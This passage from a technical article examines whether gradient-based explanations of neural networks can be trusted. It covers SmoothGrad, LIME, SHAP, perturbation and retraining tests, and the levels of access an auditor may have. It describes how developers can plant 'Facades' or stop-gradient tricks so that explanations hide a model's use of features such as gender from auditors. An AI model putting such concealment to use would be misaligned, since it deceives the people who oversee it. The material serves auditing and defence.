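rounds off the corners. The slope of softplus climbs from 0.12 at $x = -2/\beta$ to 0.88 at $x = 2/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ spreads the turn over a wider range. Their limit on how far the gradient can turn is proportional to $\beta$.

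Dombrowski and colleagues made this replacement only when computing explanations and kept the original network for predictions. With $\beta$ around 1, the manipulated images' explanations again resembled the original ones. The smoothed explanations were substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones, even when attacked directly. SmoothGrad resisted manipulation about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

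They proved that, for a network with one layer, softplus gives exactly the average gradient under noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution. SmoothGrad's resistance also follows from the earlier limit, applied to slopes instead of outputs. If a model's slopes never exceed $M$, the averaged gradient changes at a rate of at most $0.8M/\sigma$ as the input moves. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) state a similar result in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, with 0.5 instead of 0.8. But 0.5 is too low, because the function $|x|$ has slopes of size 1 and its averaged gradient can change at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$.

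Smoothing does not protect against every altered model. Smoothing by replacing ReLUs cannot work on the cubic Facade, which has none. The credit model altered to hide its use of gender is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and averaging it over any amount of noise returns the same misleading weights.

### The price of smoothing

A smoothed explanation describes a different function from the one that makes the predictions. Suppose a lender's score is flat except for a jump of 4 at an income of 1. For an applicant with an income of 0.7, the true slope is zero, but SmoothGrad with noise of 0.2 gives a slope of about 2.6. The true slope correctly implies that earning 0.1 more would not change the score, while the smoothed slope is a better clue that earning 0.4 more would raise it.

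*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the two functions' gradients the explanation gap. The gap is usually impossible to compute, because many methods do not specify the smoother function they explain. The paper instead measures how much fine detail a method's map contains and compares it with the detail in the plain gradient map. The scores below, in arbitrary units, come from two versions of a small convolutional network, one trained with ReLU and the other with a smoother activation function.

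| Method | Detail, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Detail, smoother | Gap, smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with the smoother function gave simpler plain gradients than SmoothGrad could extract from the ReLU network, and they are the true gradients of the network that makes the predictions. But the developer has to choose the smoother function before training, so it does not help someone explain an existing ReLU network. Among pretrained ImageNet models, SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer, an image model built on the design used for language models. Grad-CAM had the largest gap for both.

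These scores are a rough guide at best. Two maps can contain the same amount of detail but highlight different pixels, so the small gap for Integrated Gradients does not show that its maps match the gradient. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even for a model with a Facade. A zero gap therefore means only that the explanation gives the deployed model's true slopes, which can still be a poor guide to how the model handles real inputs.

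### Methods that use only outputs

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients in their usual forms, but they run the model on altered inputs, many of which are unlike real data. Agarwal and colleagues studied a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. The weight it gives to feature $i$ settles, with enough samples, at

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2},$$

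where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. By Stein's lemma, this is the same value that SmoothGrad approaches. The cubic Facade would therefore mislead this version of LIME by exactly as much as SmoothGrad, although it never computes a slope. Wang and colleagues' expectation that LIME would be unaffected holds for the cubic Facade if LIME removes words, but not if it adds noise to their embeddings.

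With few noisy copies of an input, SmoothGrad and a linear fit can give very different slopes. For the small, steep wave, SmoothGrad's slope was off by around 1 with 50 copies. Fitting a line to the outputs of the same copies leaves an error of about 0.001, because the wave barely changes the outputs. But an ordinary linear fit needs more copies than there are input values, which means over 150,000 for a typical ImageNet photograph. On the ordinary models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad needed fewer copies than the linear fit to give a stable result.

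SHAP has a similar weakness because it runs the model on sentences with missing words. With the quadratic Facade, removing "good" leaves the merged logit at 2, while removing "the" lowers it to 0, so SHAP gives all the credit to "the". But replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the logit from 2 to −2, and replacing "the" with "a" leaves it at 2. The model still relies on the first word for every real sentence, and the Facade has changed only its response to incomplete sentences.

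In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that calculations like SHAP's could produce misleading attributions, because they combine features of the input and the baseline into new inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that a developer can deliberately mislead both methods by controlling how a model behaves on such inputs. Feature visualisation has a similar weakness, because the images it creates are also far from natural ones.

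## Can an explanation be tested by looking only at outputs?

LIME and SHAP build explanations from a model's outputs. People also use outputs to check gradient-based explanations, in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| Test | What the tester compares | What it can reveal about a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction check | The outputs of two models on the same inputs | Nothing |
| Perturbation test | Outputs before and after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest | Whether the ranking matches the effects of large changes |
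| Local query | Outputs at two inputs a small step apart | The average slope over that step |

### Unchanged predictions

People who compress, retrain or edit a model usually check whether its accuracy or labels stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that adding a Facade to BERT classifiers left 98% to 99% of the labels unchanged, so those classifiers would have passed. The check compares only outputs, so it cannot detect a change in gradients. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists a more useful version in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. The tester changes the weights while keeping the predictions nearly fixed, then measures how much the explanation changes.

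Fairness audits often rely on outputs too. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model's outputs can meet every standard fairness criterion even when the model reasons differently about different groups. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get approved, but the model penalises one of them more for debt.

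Suppose a lender scores one group with $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and the other with $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1.5$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt. An applicant with an income of 1.5 and a debt of 1 gets a logit of 1 under both formulas. With an income of 2 and the same debt, the logits are 2 and 1.5. A tester who can choose the applicants would soon find that the lender scores the groups differently. The tester could also detect discrimination in the altered credit model, whose gradient makes gender look irrelevant, because a man and a woman with the same income get very different chances of a loan. Output tests fail only when the difference lies in slopes along directions in which real applicants' data never vary.

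*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows why good accuracy is not enough to determine which features matter. Equally accurate models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so a single ranking for all of them that orders every pair of features must be wrong about some of the models. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

### Estimating a slope from two outputs

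A tester can estimate a slope without a backward pass by querying the model a step $s$ to either side of the input. This estimate is called a central difference:

$$\frac{f(x+s) - f(x-s)}{2s}.$$

For the small, steep wave $2x + 0.001\sin(10000x)$, the true slope at zero is 12. The estimate depends on the step.

| Step $s$ | Estimated slope at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 |
| 0.001 | 1.46 |
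| 0.0001 | 10.4 |
| 0.00001 | 11.98 |

With a step of 0.01, the wave repeats about 32 times between the two queries. The earlier limit on average slopes means the wave can change the estimate by at most 0.1, so the estimate stays close to 2, the slope of the line without the wave.

A gradient-Lipschitz bound $b$ limits the error. The estimate equals the average slope between $x - s$ and $x + s$. At a distance $t$ from $x$ the slope differs from its value at $x$ by at most $bt$, and the average distance is $s/2$, so

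$$\text{error} \le \frac{bs}{2}.$$

If $b = 1$, a step of 0.01 gives the slope to within 0.005. For the wave, $b$ is 100,000, so the same step gives an error limit of 500, which is too large to be useful. The actual error is about 10.

Shrinking the step eventually causes a different problem, because computers and online services round their outputs. If each output is off by up to $r$, the total error can reach $r/s + bs/2$, which is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2r/b}$. For a service that reports probabilities to four decimal places, $r$ is 0.00005. With $b = 1$, the best step is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.01. With $b = 100$, the best step is 0.001 and the error can reach 0.1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) changed features by less than 1% of their range and found that the outputs stayed the same because of rounding.

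The tester also needs a value for $b$, which can't be determined from outputs alone because any finite set of queries leaves gaps where a steep wave could fit.

Estimating a whole gradient takes two queries per input component, or about 300,000 for a typical ImageNet photograph. Checking a reported gradient takes far fewer. If it is correct, moving the input in the direction of the gradient should raise the output at a rate equal to the gradient's length. When a programmer used stop-gradient to make the lender's logit appear to depend on shoe size, the software returned $(2, -1, 5)$, which has a length of 5.48. The real slope in that direction is only 0.91, so two queries are enough to show that the reported gradient is wrong. The same test can miss an omitted input. If the software returned $(0, -1, 0)$, which hides the role of income, the slope in that direction would be 1, as expected,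 and the tester would have to vary income separately to find the error.

A Facade passes this check because its slopes are real. In the toy language, the cubic Facade gives the article "the" a slope of −20, and a central difference with a step of 0.01 also gives −20.0. Doubts arise only with a larger step, such as the distance of 2 between "a" and "the", over which the average slope is zero. A tester who can only type words can calculate that average but not the central difference, since no word lies 0.01 away from "the".

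### Is the changed gradient wrong?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the gradient as a measure of how predictions respond to small changes to the input. By that standard the merged model's gradient is correct, because the Facade is part of the merged model and the gradient gives the true effect of a tiny change.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite view and call such gradients "completely unreliable indicators of a model's actual reasoning". People look at a saliency map to learn what drove a prediction, and the Facade contributed almost nothing to the predictions. Similarly, Günther and colleagues say that someone who receives a gradient may take it as evidence of how moderate changes would affect the outcome.

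The disagreement is mostly about how large a change in $x$ to consider. At zero, the wave's slope of 12 implies that raising $x$ by 0.00001 adds 0.00012 to the output, which is correct to the last digit shown. It also implies that raising $x$ by 0.01 adds 0.12, but the real increase is 0.0195.

The complaint seems justified for text, because nobody can change a word a hundredth of the way to another word, so the slope at "the" describes inputs that never occur. It is weaker for photographs, where noise and compression do cause tiny changes and a steep slope may be a weakness that an attacker can exploit. So the gradient correctly describes the altered model, but it is false to conclude from it that "this word drove the prediction". When stop-gradient makes software report a gradient that differs from the model's actual slope, the reported gradient is wrong whether or not one accepts the complaint.

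Bilodeau and colleagues state a theorem supporting the gradient. It says that the gradient always correctly shows whether a model's output is sensitive to changes in a feature, if the changes are small enough. Their wording implies that one distance is small enough for all differentiable models, which cannot be right. For any distance, there is a model that is flat at the input but climbs steeply within that distance, and its gradient at the input is zero, just like a constant model's. The claim holds for each model separately, with a distance that depends on the model, and someone who has only the gradient does not know that distance.

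### What a gradient rules out

Günther and colleagues' notion of an informative gradient makes this difficulty precise. For a model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, it compares the candidates that share the prediction at $x_0$ with those that also share the gradient:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \nabla g(x_0) = \nabla f(x_0)\}.$$

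The gradient is informative if, on a large enough random sample $S$ of other inputs, there is a chance above zero that the second set produces fewer patterns of values than the first:

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

Asking whether the gradient eliminates some candidate model would not be enough. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of cuts and is constant between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ eliminates the trees with a cut exactly there. But for any finite sample, another tree with the cut slightly to one side makes the same predictions on that sample, so the user has learned nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

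If the lender's logit must be linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. For example, a logit of 1 for the applicant at $(1.5, 1)$ and a gradient of $(2, -1)$ leave $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ as the only candidate. But if the logit may also contain wiggles, however small, the gradient gives no information about the linear part.

Capping the slopes does not help. Suppose no slope may exceed 3 in size and the user learns that the slope at $x_0$ is 2. Take a candidate function that has the right value at $x_0$ but a slope of 1 there and nearby. We can alter it inside a tiny interval around $x_0$ so that its slope is 2 at $x_0$, drops to 0 on either side and then returns to 1. The steeper and shallower stretches cancel, so the altered function rejoins the original before the nearest sample point. The altered function has the observed slope, stays within the cap and matches the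 original on the whole sample, so the gradient has ruled out none of the patterns.

Sample points can lie arbitrarily close to $x_0$, so this construction works only if slopes can change arbitrarily fast. A gradient-Lipschitz bound $b$ prevents that. If $b = 1$, a slope of 2 at $x_0$ must stay between 1.9 and 2.1 for a distance of 0.1, and the output must rise by between 0.195 and 0.205 over that distance. Candidates that do anything else are ruled out, and a random sample has some chance of including a point that reveals the difference.

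The same reasoning gives the distance that a reader of the gradient needs. A slope of size $m$ guarantees a change of at least $ms - bs^2/2$ over a step $s$, so it fixes the direction of the change for all steps shorter than

$$\frac{2m}{b}.$$

With a slope of 2 and $b = 1$, that distance is 4. With $b = 100{,}000$, it is 0.00004. Günther and colleagues would call the gradient informative in both cases, because their definition requires only that it convey some information. They leave measuring the amount to future work.

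The results for other explanations follow the same pattern. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth is limited. A counterfactual explanation, which shows the user an input with a different label, is uninformative for complex functions unless it comes with a guarantee that no closer input has a different label. The guarantee covers a whole region instead of the single point covered by a gradient or an example.

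The definition counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks hidden spikes are rare could still learn something from a gradient, and more from many gradients. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments for later. Requiring certainty seems fair when a developer has a reason to hide something, but it is probably too strict for an engineer debugging a model.

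### Attributions that fit opposite models

Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. For a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, this property, called completeness, is enough to fix the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model is $f(x) = x$, and another rises from 0 to 1.1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both have an attribution of 1, but raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's if the second keeps falling.

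Their theorem generalises this example to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. If the class of models is rich enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, it contains a model that has both. The proof constructs this model by changing the function further from the input, where the baseline lies.

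They express the consequence in terms of a user who tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart. Sensitivity is the user's worst detection rate over all models with the behaviour in question, and specificity is the worst rate of correctly clearing models without it. For any rule based only on such an attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do just as well.

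A worst case over all models could be too pessimistic about trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Integrated Gradients and SHAP predicted the results little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular models were simpler, which fits Günther and colleagues' account.

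One recommendation is to ask a concrete question and answer it with repeated queries. Suppose an output cannot change faster than its input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. A bump of that height must be at least 0.02 wide, so a random query in the 0.05 range has a 40% chance of hitting it, and five such queries have a 92% chance of hitting it at least once.

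The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 queries. By the same calculation, a 20-pixel watermark would take about 200 million. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, and a tester cannot learn that limit from outputs.

### Removing and inserting features

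Perturbation tests measure how the output responds to larger changes in the input. In a deletion test, the tester replaces features with a neutral value, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. A fast fall in the output counts in the explanation's favour. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a fast rise counts in its favour. Both tests use the area under the curve of recorded outputs as the score. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that nobody has to know the right explanation in advance.

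The toy language shows what these tests can catch. Both Facades give "the" a steeper slope than "good" in a sentence that contains both words, so a gradient map would rank "the" first. The table gives the probability of "positive" after changing one word. Before the change, it is 0.881 in every model.

| Model | Remove "the" | Swap "the" for "a" | Remove "good" | Swap "good" for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
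| Original | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| With cubic Facade | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| With quadratic Facade | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Removing "the" doesn't change the cubic Facade's output, so the deletion test shows that its gradient is misleading. The same test wrongly supports the quadratic Facade's gradient, because missing words distort the test's result just as they distorted SHAP's. Swapping words reveals that both gradients are misleading, because it produces only sentences that the language allows.

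Even for a linear model, the choice of replacement can change which input looks more important. In the model $2a + c$ with $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, replacing $a$ with zero changes the output by 2 and replacing $c$ with zero changes it by 3, so $c$ looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1 on average for $a$ and by 0.5 for $c$, so $a$ looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models the deletion test favours gradient times input and Integrated Gradients if the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad if it is uniform noise.

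They found the same instability in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking changed markedly with the choice of replacement. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but only because about 80% of the insertion score came from early steps, where the image is mostly filler and very unlike a photograph. Methods therefore score well if they quickly turn the filler into something the network can recognise. The network also confidently assigned many of the filler images to a class, so they were not neutral. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image reasonably normal.

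The best feature order can also differ between the two tests. Suppose an output is the larger of $0.6a$ and $b \times c$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 1, and removing $a$ doesn't change it. Yet the best insertion score comes from adding $a$ first, because $b$ and $c$ raise the output only when both are present. The best deletion score comes from removing $b$ or $c$ first.

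Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce rankings that maximise the insertion score directly, and these rankings scored better on average than those of existing methods. They see this as a principled way to get good explanations, if one accepts the test. A developer could also use it to tune an explanation to pass. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), repeat an earlier objection that such optimised rankings show how to change a prediction as much as possible, which is not the same as showing how the model made it.

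The result of a perturbation test also depends on whether the tester records logits or probabilities. In the lender's model with $5x_3$ added to both logits, setting the shoe size to zero lowers the "approve" logit from 7 to 2 but leaves the probability at 0.881. A test scored by logits would therefore support the gradient's ranking of shoe size as the most important feature. Srinivas and Fleuret argue more generally that, under their second reading of the logits, a change in a logit measures how much more or less typical of its class the altered image has become, which need not be related to how the model classifies it. They recommend scoring perturbation tests by probabilities or accuracy.

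Researchers have only partly adopted this approach. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) scores both tests by softmax probability, over 100 steps. Picard and colleagues describe the tests in terms of logits, and Møller and colleagues give the logit of the predicted class as one possible score. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the prediction flips as the tester removes 5% of the tokens at a time. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the number of flips, but counting flips misses any change that does not cross a class boundary, such as a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51.

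### Retraining before the test

When accuracy falls after a deletion, the model may have lost important evidence, or it may be failing because images with grey patches are unlike those it was trained on. To distinguish these causes, Hooker and colleagues introduced a test called ROAR in 2019. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. By this test, many popular explanation methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

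Cai and colleagues trace much of that result to pixels with negative scores, which count as evidence for a rival class but often show part of the object. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first and leaves the negative ones in place, so the new model can learn from them. Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked pixels, freeze most of the original network and retrain only its last layer. They compare this with removing the pixels whose scores have the largest absolute values. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means the method better separated useful pixels from useless ones.

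| Classifier and dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first everywhere except on the transformer. Cai and colleagues had expected this on theoretical grounds, so they take the results on the smaller datasets as a sign that their test works. This reasoning is partly circular. They also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, and Picard and colleagues showed that such a match can favour a method.

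A retrained model is also a different model. If its accuracy stays high, the remaining pixels contain information about the label, but the original model may never have used that information. Yang and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which altered inputs differ from the data the model was trained on, but retraining the model changes the function that the explanation was about.

### Randomising the weights

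Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. Unlike an output-preserving change, this destroys the network's predictions. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as layers were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero as it passes back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several layers had been randomised, a person could still make out the photographed bird in their maps, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones.

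A second check used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation method gave the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, its maps could not be showing how an image relates to its correct label.

These checks can rule out a method, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favour. The gradient of a model with a Facade would also pass, because it changes when the weights do. Møller and colleagues report that their optimised rankings also pass the weight check.

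*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* includes a related check that doesn't change the model. It compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another random class, and close similarity counts as a fault. This would detect a large function added to every logit. With a shoe-size term of $5x_3$, the two logit gradients are $(2, -1, 5)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$, and they become more alike as the added slope grows.

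### What access to the weights adds

Most outside evaluators start with very little access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an external regulator as the typical investigator with black-box access, meaning access to inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. White-box access includes the weights. Definitions of grey-box access, which lies between the two, vary. *AI Forensics* uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of a deployed system, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, such as embeddings, activations or log-probabilities.

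The distinction matters for gradients because each further kind of access makes another check possible.

| What the evaluator can use | Checks on an explanation |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Perturbation tests that count flips |
| Probabilities | Perturbation tests scored by probability, and local queries for inputs that vary smoothly |
| Embeddings as inputs | Local queries between words |
| Gradients from the developer's software | Comparing reported slopes with local queries |
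| Weights and architecture | Computing gradients independently, measuring how fast they change, comparing each logit with the average logit, randomising or retraining the model |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) proposes giving outside evaluators gradients without full access to the model, so that they could look for hidden triggers or signs that the model relies on sensitive attributes. A sensitive attribute that consistently ranks high is a good reason to investigate, but the altered credit model shows that a low rank is not good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the attribute. An evaluator who receives gradients from the developer's software also has to trust that software's backward pass or check it with local queries.

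An evaluator who has the weights can run the backward pass in independent code, which defeats a hidden stop-gradient. The evaluator can also compute how sharply the slopes change around an input, although proving a bound for a whole region is still hard for a large network. Finding a Facade by inspecting the weights may be harder. In the BERT experiments, the merged model was the same size as the standard large version of BERT and ran on the same code. Blocks of zeros in its weight matrices revealed its two halves, but Wang and colleagues note that a developer could try to hide them by shuffling the rows and columns and replacing the zeros with small random numbers. They did not study how well this would work.

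According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access evaluators get to the leading systems, and often let them only send queries through an interface. *Expanding External Access* adds that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, so the results depend on how the evaluator searches.

Weights also do not show which changes to an input are realistic. An evaluator who has only the altered credit formula cannot tell that its huge slopes for income and tax cancel, because the formula does not show that everyone pays tax at 40%. That rule is in the data, which *Frontier AI Auditing* treats as a separate kind of access that even an evaluator with all the weights may lack.
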